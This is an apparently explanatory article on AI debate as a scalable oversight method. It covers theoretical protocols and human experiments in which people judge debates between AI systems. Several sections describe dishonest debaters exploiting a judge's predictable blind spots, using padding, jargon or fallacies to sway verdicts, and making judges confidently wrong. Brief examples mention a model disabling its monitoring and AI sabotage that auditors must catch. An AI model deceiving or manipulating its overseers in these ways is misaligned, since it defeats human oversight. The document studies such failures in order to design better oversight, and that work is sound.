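The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It also requires Bob to have more computing power than Alice. The bound on how much more grows about eightfold with each additional sub-claim, so the theory works only if Alice splits each claim into a handful of parts. The proof constructs Bob's estimates with a procedure that already has access to the true answers, so it shows that a good Bob exists but does not show that training will find one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her. A faulty definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem of the paper's first version. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error, and became co-authors.

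### How many judgments a debate needs

Barnes and Christiano's problem is about what Bob can find, not how long the judge must spend reading. In their 2026 work on cross-examination, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a question as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide it correctly. For a question that depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the minimum is about 20 bits, and letting the judge check places at random saves at most a few of them. The number can be this small because the theory assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob needs only ten bits to identify one of 1,024 steps, but in an obfuscated argument he doesn't know which step is flawed.

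Li and colleagues worked out what a debate requires when Bob can't find the flaw. In their protocol, Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and states an answer for each. Bob calculates ρ for the split, and if it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with higher odds for those that matter more to the conclusion, and Alice has to split that one too. After a fixed number of levels, the judge checks the sub-claim they have reached.

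Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies support her, and Bob picks one of those 66 at random. If a majority doesn't really support her, at least 17 of the 66 sub-claims are false, so he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one. Over three levels of this kind, the chance that a lie leads to a false final claim is at least 1 in 64. With 293 repetitions, Bob would have a 99% chance of catching a lying Alice, while a full search would cover 99³, or 970,299, final claims. Bob has to understand how the conclusion depends on Alice's answers, but he doesn't have to know which of them are wrong.

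The protocol handles the same stable arguments as the earlier prover-estimator debate, but with stronger guarantees. They hold for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on how Alice plays, which makes it harder to reach in training.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better. If ρ is the same at each of *d* levels, Bob and the judge together must consult human judgment roughly ρ^*d* times. This count includes the cases where Bob only predicts what a person would say, so computers may do much of this work. For an argument with 1,000 steps that must all be true, any protocol needs at least 800 such consultations to be right 90% of the time.

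The proof assumes that a protocol can ask people questions but can't make use of how they reach their answers. Li and colleagues suggest looking for further progress by relaxing this assumption, though they doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead drops the second debater and has a single AI system prove its answer to the judge. According to Li and colleagues, one version of this approach requires a calculation that stays correct when a small share of the human answers are wrong, a requirement closely related to stability.

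### What nobody has shown for real research questions

Nobody has yet shown that the important arguments in AI research are stable, though some probably are. If a successor solves far more tasks than its predecessor, a few wrong results won't change the comparison. Arguments for safety claims are often less stable. The claim that a model never disables its monitoring is false if it does so once, so ρ is as large as the number of situations the claim covers. A developer could settle for a weaker claim, such as that the model does this in fewer than 1 in 10,000 situations. If Alice reports no failures, ρ for that claim is about 10,000, and Bob needs about as many checks as he would testing situations at random. Debate gives him no advantage at that level of the argument, but it may still help settle what happened in a particular test.

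Mathematical proofs are unstable too, since one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest in their work on prover-estimator debate that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and use estimates only for claims that rest on noisy evidence. They call this division an optimistic hope. Much of AI research mixes mathematics with noisy evidence, as when a formula for predicting a model's performance rests on measurements from smaller models.

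An honest Alice must also know the answer to every sub-claim she might have to defend. This is doubtful when her confidence comes from experience, as with the researcher who expects a method to fail. Bob needs abilities close to Alice's, because the proof for prover-estimator debate builds his strategy from hers. Two copies of the same model would meet this condition, but an older model arguing against its successor might not.

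The repeated debates also require a judge who rarely makes mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly rules against 1% of true final claims. Over 293 repetitions, a truthful Alice would lose about three times, and a lying Alice with the smallest possible chance of exposure would lose about seven times. The developer could no longer treat a single loss as proof of a lie, and would need many more debates to tell whether Alice was lying. Errors that always favour the same kind of claim would be worse, because more repetitions don't average them out. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, would need evidence on all of these points from debates about actual research.

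## What must the human judge be able to follow?

Every debate protocol described so far ends with a person answering a small question, and its guarantees hold only if that person is reliable. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, lists "good human input" as a separate requirement for debate, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments.

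To give good input, the judge has to understand the question, hear about everything that matters to it, be able to check a single step, and recognise a refutation. The judge will still make some mistakes, but these have to be random, with no pattern that a debater can learn.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes debate as a way to amplify the judge's abilities. A biased judge who gives up those biases when a debater exposes them can rule better than any unaided person. But if a judge accepts whatever supports their biases, the debaters will learn to supply more of it. Irving and Askell therefore suspect, though they call this only an intuition, that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for those below it.

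### Understanding the question and what bears on it

In the training-recipe example, Alice claims that the new recipe leaves the model's behaviour "otherwise unchanged". The judge has to know what counts as a change. If the new model declines 2% more requests, some people would call its behaviour unchanged and others wouldn't. A dishonest Alice can exploit this by claiming that nothing changed at all, then switching to "nothing changed on average" when Bob finds a counterexample. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision, notes that dishonest debaters in OpenAI's experiments with people won through ambiguous language of this kind. Barnes and Christiano's remedy was to let Bob question a copy of Alice saved from earlier in the debate. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't adjust its definitions to fit what was said there.

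No definition will settle every disagreement. Irving and Askell expect that even well-informed people will continue to disagree about which outcomes are good, and they suggest doing nothing, or gathering more data, when a decision depends on such a disagreement. If the decision is whether to adopt a new training recipe, that would mean keeping the old one.

The judge also depends on the debaters to bring up what matters, and they have a reason to do so only if it could change the verdict. Suppose the new recipe makes the successor's internal workings harder to inspect. If the question covers only performance and behaviour, Bob gains nothing by mentioning this, and the judge may never hear of it. The question therefore has to cover everything the developer cares about.

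A judge who hears all the relevant facts may still weigh them wrongly. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates about detective stories and explain their verdicts. Those who focused on physical evidence named the culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. Pointing judges towards physical evidence might help, but better judges may focus on it anyway.

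How deeply the judge should understand the answer depends on what debate is meant to achieve. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman describes the hope that any answer people rely on will eventually rest on a case where a person "fully understood why that answer is correct". Irving and colleagues' game requires less understanding, since the judge understands one final step and trusts that Bob, the opposing debater, would have led the debate to a worse one if he could. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so the arguments a judge sees may not be the debaters' real reasons.

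### Checking a single step

Even after a claim has been split 20 times, the last step can be hard to judge. For example, to decide whether both models stopped before deleting a file, the judge has to read a log written for specialists and know which commands needed permission. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges disagreed widely about individual steps, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

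Zhang and colleagues worked out what can be guaranteed when the person checking may make mistakes. In their model, a single AI system defends a claim while a person checks parts of it. Their example is an organiser reviewing a conference schedule that the AI says has no conflicts. The organiser repeatedly picks a requirement at random, such as that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap, and checks whether the schedule meets it. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it only after many checks pass.

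Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim would pass a flawless check, and *c* the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). If the schedule breaks one of its 20 requirements and the organiser carries out the check correctly 95% of the time, this limit is 1 − 0.95 × 0.05, or 95.25%. It takes 62 passes in a row to bring the chance of accepting the bad schedule below 5%.

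A second bound covers true claims. The chance of accepting one is at least the product, over all the rounds, of the chances that the AI answers adequately and the person checks correctly. Even if the AI always answers well, 62 checks at 95% reliability guarantee only about a 4% chance of accepting a good schedule, so this organiser might reject almost every one. At 99.9% reliability, 59 checks are enough and the guaranteed chance rises to 94%.

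If Bob, the opponent, knows where the conflict is and points to it, *q* is zero, and a single check by the 95% reliable organiser lets the bad schedule through at most 5% of the time. However, *c* has to hold for every question the exchange might lead to, including one that a dishonest debater chose because people tend to get it wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at when several small checks are better than one large one. Small checks are easier, but they divide the person's effort and give a true claim more chances to fail. In an example of verifying the product of two matrices (tables of numbers), five small random checks met both error targets, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort did not. Zhang and colleagues assumed how much mental effort each check takes, and their simulations used AI models in both roles, so their work doesn't measure *c* for real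 people.

### Recognising a refutation

Suppose Alice says that both models left the file alone, and Bob replies that the trial model deleted it and then restored it from a backup. The judge has to see that Bob's reply defeats her statement, however confidently she answers him. The judge also has to see whether her wider claim fails with it. If that claim needed every test to match, it fails, but if she offered the file as one of 400 examples, the claim may survive.

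Exposing an opponent's mistake doesn't always prove one's own case. In the original game, each debater may defend a different answer, and both can argue badly. A judge who rewards whoever caught the other in an error may then choose the wrong answer. This is less of a problem when Alice makes a claim and Bob only has to show that it fails.

In Irving and Askell's pessimistic case, the judge has such strong confirmation bias that they accept misleading evidence for a view they favour and reject any explanation of what is wrong with that evidence. The opposing debater can find the flaw and state it clearly, and will still lose. So whether lying is harder than refuting a lie depends partly on the judge.

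### Why errors with a pattern are the hard case

The judge's mistakes do more harm if a debater can predict them. In the recipe example, a judge who gets 99% of the final steps right still gets about 10,000 wrong.

Suppose the mistakes come from tiredness, so that each ruling independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. A dishonest Bob who attacks a true claim can't predict which rulings will be wrong, so he wins about one debate in a hundred. If three such judges erred independently and decided by majority, he would win about 3 in 10,000.

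Now suppose the judge always misreads the same 10,000 steps, perhaps because a harmless command in them looks like an attempt to gain access. Bob can lead the debate to any final step he likes. If he can predict the judge's rulings, he has to consider only about a hundred steps on average to find one the judge will get wrong. He then wins every time, so repeating the debate doesn't help. Similarly, a dishonest Alice can often arrange her argument so that the false step is one the judge will accept.

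Voudouris, Witte and Akata analysed this kind of judge hacking in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). They show that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that a judge has to be reliable on the worst claims a debater can reach, not just on average, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Kovařík and Carey had already proposed rating a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019). By that standard, a debate under the judge in the example scores badly, even though the judge is right 99% of the time.

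People's errors seem to have patterns. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side of each detective debate to use padding, jargon, logical fallacies or a misleading early emphasis. Verdicts moved towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it accused the real culprit. The researchers told the models to use these tricks, so the experiment doesn't show how often a debater would discover them in training.

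Training would reward a debater for discovering arguments that lead the judge to a wrong verdict. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) treats debate as a learning problem and shows that a small number of wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what the model learns. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that persuading an AI judge is often easier than solving the task, so the same risk exists with AI judges.

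### Letting Bob overrule the judge

A debate could be designed to tolerate the judge's blind spots even if nobody knows where they are. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share, ε, of questions. The result depends heavily on which questions the developer counts when measuring that share. A judge might do well on the questions people normally face, while trained debaters steer towards strange questions that are rare in that set and that the judge mostly gets wrong. The developer can instead count the questions that the debaters bring to the judge, but then it has to assume that the judge is good at those.

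In UK AISI's proposed protocol, Bob may mark at most a fraction ε of all questions, and he can replace the judge's answer with his own whenever the debate reaches one of them. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on the judge being right about any particular small set of questions.

The list of questions Bob would mark is far too long to write down, so the developer saves a copy of Bob before the debate and asks it whether to mark each question that comes up. The developer can test the copy on random questions to see whether it marks too many. The copy must have worked out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard, and UK AISI has no definite solution to this problem.

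The protocol also makes it harder for an honest Alice to win. In the recipe example, every final step has to be true, so Bob can win by marking any one of them. Alice's argument can succeed only if it tolerates some wrong answers, much like the stable arguments that prover-estimator debate requires. A reader of the post pointed out that even those arguments may fail, because the questions relevant to one dispute can be a tiny fraction of all questions. If there are 105 million possible questions about a company's models and ε is 1%, Bob can mark all 1,048,576 steps in Alice's argument.

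### What a jury adds

Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that juries could reduce judge hacking. The idea rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter, and its reliability increases as the group grows.

A jury of seven judges who each err 30% of the time reaches the wrong majority verdict when at least four of them err. If their errors are independent, exactly four err 9.7% of the time, five 2.5%, six 0.4% and all seven 0.02%, so the jury is wrong about 12.6% of the time. But if a shared bias leads them all to make the same mistakes, the jury is wrong 30% of the time, as often as a single judge.

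Most juries would fall between these extremes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) used a formula for correlated votes to predict the accuracy of juries made up of copies of one AI model to within two percentage points. The table applies this formula to the seven judges. Its last column shows how many independent judges would produce equally steady votes, using a formula from *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges.

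| Correlation between the judges' errors | Chance of a wrong majority | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.6% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 18.6% | 4.4 |
| 0.25 | 23.8% | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 27.9% | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 29.4% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 30% | 1 |

Correlations within the AI juries were about 0.66 to 0.97 on one of the tests, so adding more copies of the same model would help very little. People probably differ more from each other, but even at a correlation of 0.25, a jury of any size is worth no more than four independent judges.

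The 30% error rate is also an average over many questions, and a dishonest debater will look for the questions where people do worst. Suppose each of the seven judges has a 60% chance of being wrong on one such question. Even if their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong 71% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

A diverse jury makes such questions harder to find, because its members have different blind spots. Suppose a trick always fools two of the seven judges and doesn't affect the other five, who err independently 30% of the time. The majority is then wrong 47% of the time. That is much worse than the 12.6% when all seven err independently at that rate, but the trick would always fool a single judge with the same blind spot. Diversity works best when the judges are already good. If the other five err only 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 8% of the time.

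Carro and colleagues list four questions about juries that Voudouris, Witte and Akata leave open: how to use the judges' confidence, how to make a jury diverse, whether its members should talk before voting, and whether to mix people with AI models. Their own experiments give preliminary answers. Among human judges, weighting votes by confidence worked best.

### Studying the judges

Irving and Askell wrote their 2019 paper to persuade social scientists to work on these questions. Most AI safety researchers have a background in machine learning, which doesn't prepare them to design careful experiments on people. Irving and Askell also argued that researchers could run such experiments without waiting for better AI, because people can play the debaters as well as the judge. Human debaters are useful because some problems may appear only in realistic arguments about values, which the AI systems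 of 2019 couldn't conduct.

UK AISI's agenda continues this programme. UK AISI wants to know whether giving judges more time improves their rulings enough to make up for getting fewer rulings, and whether people can tell from an AI's tone or crispness if it is trustworthy on a subject they don't know. It also wants to know whether judges given weaker AI assistants would ignore the assistants' advice or follow it too readily. Finally, it proposes testing prover-estimator debate with people playing the roles, and measuring how much a small change in the inputs alters the result.

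Attention is a particular concern when most of what a person reviews is fine. UK AISI raises this concern about human auditors who look for rare sabotage by AI systems, often in unfamiliar code. A judge who approves one sound training change after another could have the same difficulty. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list limited attention as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision in *AI alignment is a human problem*, along with biased judgement and the difficulty of verifying work that requires expertise the supervisor lacks.

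The judge's error rate is especially hard to measure on the questions that matter. Researchers can test judges on questions with known answers, but a judge of new AI research will often face questions that nobody has answered. One suggestion in the discussion of UK AISI's protocol is to have teams with more expertise and time answer the same questions, which would catch some of the judge's errors but miss any that the experts share. Another is to raise ε until debates stop being useful for the work at hand, then lower it a little. The developer would then know how much judge error debate can guard against while remaining useful, but not how often the judge is actually wrong.

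## How well do people judge AI debates in experiments?

Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only on questions whose answers they already know, so experiments have used questions about stories, health claims, facts about technology and detective puzzles. Most of the judges were lay people who spent a few minutes on each debate. Debate made no difference to their accuracy in some experiments, and in others it brought them close to the accuracy of someone who had read all the evidence. The results seem to depend a lot on whether the judges had anything they could trust besides the debaters' word.

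### The first experiments

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer to questions about science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to look through a story and choose between two answers. They did better when they also saw short passages that the writers had picked as evidence, but adding the writers' arguments did not help them further.

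This might have been because the writers had not replied to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added counter-arguments and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. Judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and the selected passages, and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference is small enough to be chance.

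In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped judges who could not read the story. The debaters were people, mostly members of New York University's debate team. They had read the story and could quote short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the 154 debates.

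To find out whether the opponent made the difference, Michael and colleagues also tested consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer. The expert had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer, so a judge who always agreed would be right about half the time. Judges were right 74% of the time. In about half of their wrong verdicts, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest expert. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the honest debater had not used important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round.

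When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less, often repeated itself and was bad at deceiving judges, so they had little need for an opponent to point out its false claims.

A few months later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clear benefit with AI debaters. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one a model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. People who could read the stories had scored about 89% on a similar set of questions. Letting judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy.

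In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters and consultants were. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because the honest side gained more than the dishonest one. With consultants, greater persuasiveness made verdicts less accurate. This is encouraging for debate, since training would make debaters more persuasive, but they only selected arguments and did not train the models to win.

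### Why a hidden text is a poor stand-in for a gap in ability

In both experiments the debaters knew more than the judges but weren't necessarily better at reasoning. The judges could have answered most of the questions themselves if they had read the story, and once a debater quoted the decisive sentence, they could understand it as well as the debater did. By contrast, the judge of a new training recipe might be unable to interpret the logs even with access to all of them.

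The marked quotes also gave the judge evidence that neither debater could fake. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way of finding out. In AI research, logs could similarly help a judge check claims about what happened in a particular run, but they are much less useful for checking why a method works or whether it will still work on a larger model.

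The stories also made judging easier because the judges had no firm opinions about stories they had never read. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges began within five percentage points of even odds in 91% of debates. Someone who has worked on training methods for ten years will rarely be that neutral about a new method.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges assessed claims, for example that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds and could cite scientific sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions.

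Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 15 points among mainstream judges and by 5 points among sceptics. Both groups gained 7 points from debate, but consultancy made mainstream judges 7 points worse and sceptics 5 points better. Mainstream judges who started out right ended up wrong 60% of the time when a consultant argued for the wrong answer.

The experiment is a weak test of whether debate can correct false beliefs, because before the debates the sceptics judged individual claims about as accurately as the mainstream judges did (62% versus 64% correct).

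Carro and colleagues designed a harder test, with results published in October 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten topics in science and technology. One pair is about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and then concluded the idea wasn't viable. Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to pick the false statement. The researchers first asked the judges about general beliefs of this kind, and about half of the judges held the false belief.

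The experiments had 507 participants, and each saw only one debate or consulted one expert. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. In the main debate condition, 92 judges picked a statement, read the debate and then picked again. The number who were right rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%). Nineteen judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Judges with a false general belief improved more, from 20% to 44%, while the others went from 62% to 70%.

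Consultancy, in which a judge questions a single expert, did not improve accuracy. Among 80 judges, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, more than it did after debates.

The judges in the debate condition clearly improved, but it is less clear that they could tell which side was right. Their final accuracy was 57.6%, where chance is 50%, and with only 92 judges that is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 47% and 67%. Two other groups also read a debate and answered before discussing it with others. Including them gives 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, which is better than chance but still leaves about four in ten verdicts wrong.

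The comparison with consultancy is also less certain than the headline figures suggest. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was nine points higher than the consultancy group's, but that difference could be due to chance in groups of this size.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes a judge's general belief or only the answer to one question. Another 89 judges read a debate and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. For example, after a debate about American policy in the 1970s, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, close to the result for judges who answered the question under debate. With so few judges, however, a score of 58.4% can't be distinguished from guessing.

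### Can a developer rely on confident verdicts?

In both Carro's and Khan's experiments, judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Across a pooled set of verdicts, Carro and colleagues found an accuracy of 61.3%, which rose to 74% among verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 improved accuracy by only one more percentage point and left 28% of the verdicts. When Khan and colleagues dropped verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy was 94%.

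A developer could therefore promote a change only when the judge is confident, and otherwise keep the old training recipe. This would work less well against debaters that have learned to make judges confidently wrong. The consultancy results show that a single persuasive AI system can raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. Rahman and colleagues found that judges were less overconfident after debates than after consultancy, but still overconfident, especially when they reported confidence above 80%.

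### Juries of people

To test voting, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. They formed the groups after the experiment, so the members never met. The share of groups with a correct majority rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, the share rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for human judges in the study.

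Simple voting did about as well as Condorcet's theorem would predict. If three judges err independently and each is right 59% of the time, their majority is right 63% of the time. Of the 72 groups, 47 were right with weighted votes and 45 with equal ones, so it would take a larger experiment to show whether weighting by confidence helps.

Discussing the debate did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. In one condition, small groups discussed it in a chat room for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each judge discussed it with two AI models that defended opposite statements, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

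### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge the debates, with mixed results. The table shows six of these models, which judged without instructions about what to believe.

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
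| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Most of these facts were probably in the larger models' training data, so a debate could add little information but could still lead the models to abandon a correct answer.

To make the models more like people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed them to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60%, but left Claude Sonnet 4 at about 51%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told each model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if the debate gave it good enough reasons. A model that held on to a false belief may have given the first instruction more weight.

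Rahman and colleagues had better results with a similar method. They gave GPT-4o their human judges' characteristics, including age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs, and its accuracy after debates was 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Without these profiles, its accuracy was 69.8%. Together, the two studies suggest that an AI judge's performance depends heavily on the model and the prompt, so it is risky to replace people with one without testing it on the same questions.

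With panels of AI judges, the mix of models mattered more than the number of judges. Going from three judges to seven did not reliably improve accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Copies in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and they did so more often when they had been right than when they had been wrong. In panels of seven drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, and judges in the minority switched more often when they had been wrong. The researchers also gave the judges in these mixed panels different personas, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models alone.

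### Debaters who use tricks

In the experiments described so far, the researchers told the dishonest debater which answer to defend. Liu and colleagues also told it to exploit particular weaknesses of the judge. They wrote debates about four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit, the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to the facts of the story. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used one of four rhetorical devices, such as padding or jargon. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit.

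If judges would otherwise split evenly, the average shift of 8.6 points means that about 59% would choose a side when it used a device and about 41% when its opponent did. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding, but none was statistically significant on its own, so the experiment doesn't show which device sways judges most.

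Liu and colleagues showed each debate to six AI models and kept it only if the device moved at least one model's verdict towards the side using it and moved none away. They regenerated debates that failed. The 8.6 points are therefore not the effect of average jargon or padding. But training also selects for arguments that persuade the judge, which is often an AI model, so in this respect the experiment may resemble training more than a random sample of debates would. A trained debater could also combine several devices or adapt them to the judge, which the researchers did not try.

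Judges might do better if they learned to spot the devices. The 88 participants who correctly identified which side had used one chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, participants answered the question about bias only after giving their verdict, so deciding against a side may have made them more likely to call it biased, rather than the reverse.

Speaking order appeared to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was the same in every debate about a given story, and there were only four stories, so the two in which that side spoke first may just have been easier. A developer can easily control for a possible order effect by having different judges read the two sides in different orders.

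### When the AI is usually right

In most of these experiments, the judge had no reason to favour one side in advance. But a judge at an AI company would know that an AI system had proposed the change and that its proposals are usually good. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when people know that an AI is right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

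In the first experiment, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person got four questions, and the AI, GPT-3.5, answered exactly three of them correctly. Everyone could question the AI for as long as they liked. Half of the participants first read an AI-written argument for each of the two possible answers, which is roughly a one-round debate.

Participants who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. The difference was not significant, and neither group beat the 75% they would have got by always accepting the AI's answer. But those who had read both arguments did better on the questions where the AI was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, even a short debate can help people judge these cases, which matter most for safety, while hardly changing their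 overall accuracy.

The second experiment gave people far more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also got a list of AI-written questions to look into. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also reached 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 others.

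After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people treated support for any single claim in the answer as support for its conclusion. This experiment did not include a debate, and an opponent might have pointed out the faulty claim. But it shows that more time and access to sources aren't enough to make up for a misleading AI answer.

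Recchia and colleagues also question the usual comparison with consultancy. A consultant who has to defend the wrong answer half the time is a useful model of a deceptive AI, but an easy baseline to beat. They knew of no published experiment in which human judges using a scalable oversight method did better than people who consulted a modern AI model that gave its own best answer.

### Why the results differ

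The next table compares the main results. The experiments used different questions and judges, so the comparison can suggest explanations but can't prove them.

| Experiment | What judges had besides the arguments | Without or before debate | With debate | With consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories with counter-arguments, 2022 | The story, for up to five minutes | 74.8% | 72.2% | Not tested |
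| Hidden stories, human debaters, 2023 | Genuine quotes | About 50% | 84% | 74% |
| Hidden stories, GPT-4 Turbo, 2024 | Genuine quotes | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o, 2025 | Citations | 63.2% | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, Claude Opus 4.5, 2026 | Nothing | 41.3% | 57.6% | 48.8% |

Debate raised accuracy most when debaters could give judges information they lacked in a form they could trust. When judges already had the story, the arguments added nothing. In Carro's experiment, the judges had two confident, contradictory accounts and nothing to check them against. One debater said that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other answered that nobody had yet built a reliable aircraft of that kind. A photograph of a Concorde in service would have settled the matter. Claude Opus 4.5 is far stronger than GPT-4 Turbo, but this did not make up for the missing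 evidence.

Carro and colleagues suggest that part of the pattern may also arise because supplying a missing fact is easier than changing an existing belief. The results from their human judges only partly support this, because those who started with a false general belief improved the most. But these judges also had the most room to improve, and more than half of them were wrong even after the debate.

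The studies also used different kinds of judges. Michael and colleagues used many of the same people as debaters and judges, and told them the right answer after every debate so that they could learn from their mistakes. Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept the best 21. Carro's judges were paid online participants who saw one debate each. Nobody has separated the effect of practice from the effect of the quotes by giving Carro's debates to trained judges or Khan's debates to first-time judges.

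### What this implies for judges of AI research

None of these experiments used AI researchers to judge disputes about AI research. Specialists could do much better than lay people because they can read a log and know which objections are serious. They could also take hours over a decision and have someone repeat an experiment. Since the experiments found that evidence matters so much, developers could also help judges by improving the evidence they receive. Developers control what gets logged and can guarantee that neither debater has altered it.

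But expertise brings problems that lay judges of science fiction stories don't have. Researchers have strong views about methods, and sometimes a personal interest in the outcome. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that even trained court judges give too much weight to the first figure they hear. Using specialists as judges may also not narrow the gap in ability between judge and debaters, because the debates would be about work at the limit of what specialists understand. A specialist judging a much stronger successor could be in the same position as a lay person reading Claude Opus 4.5 on quantum computers.

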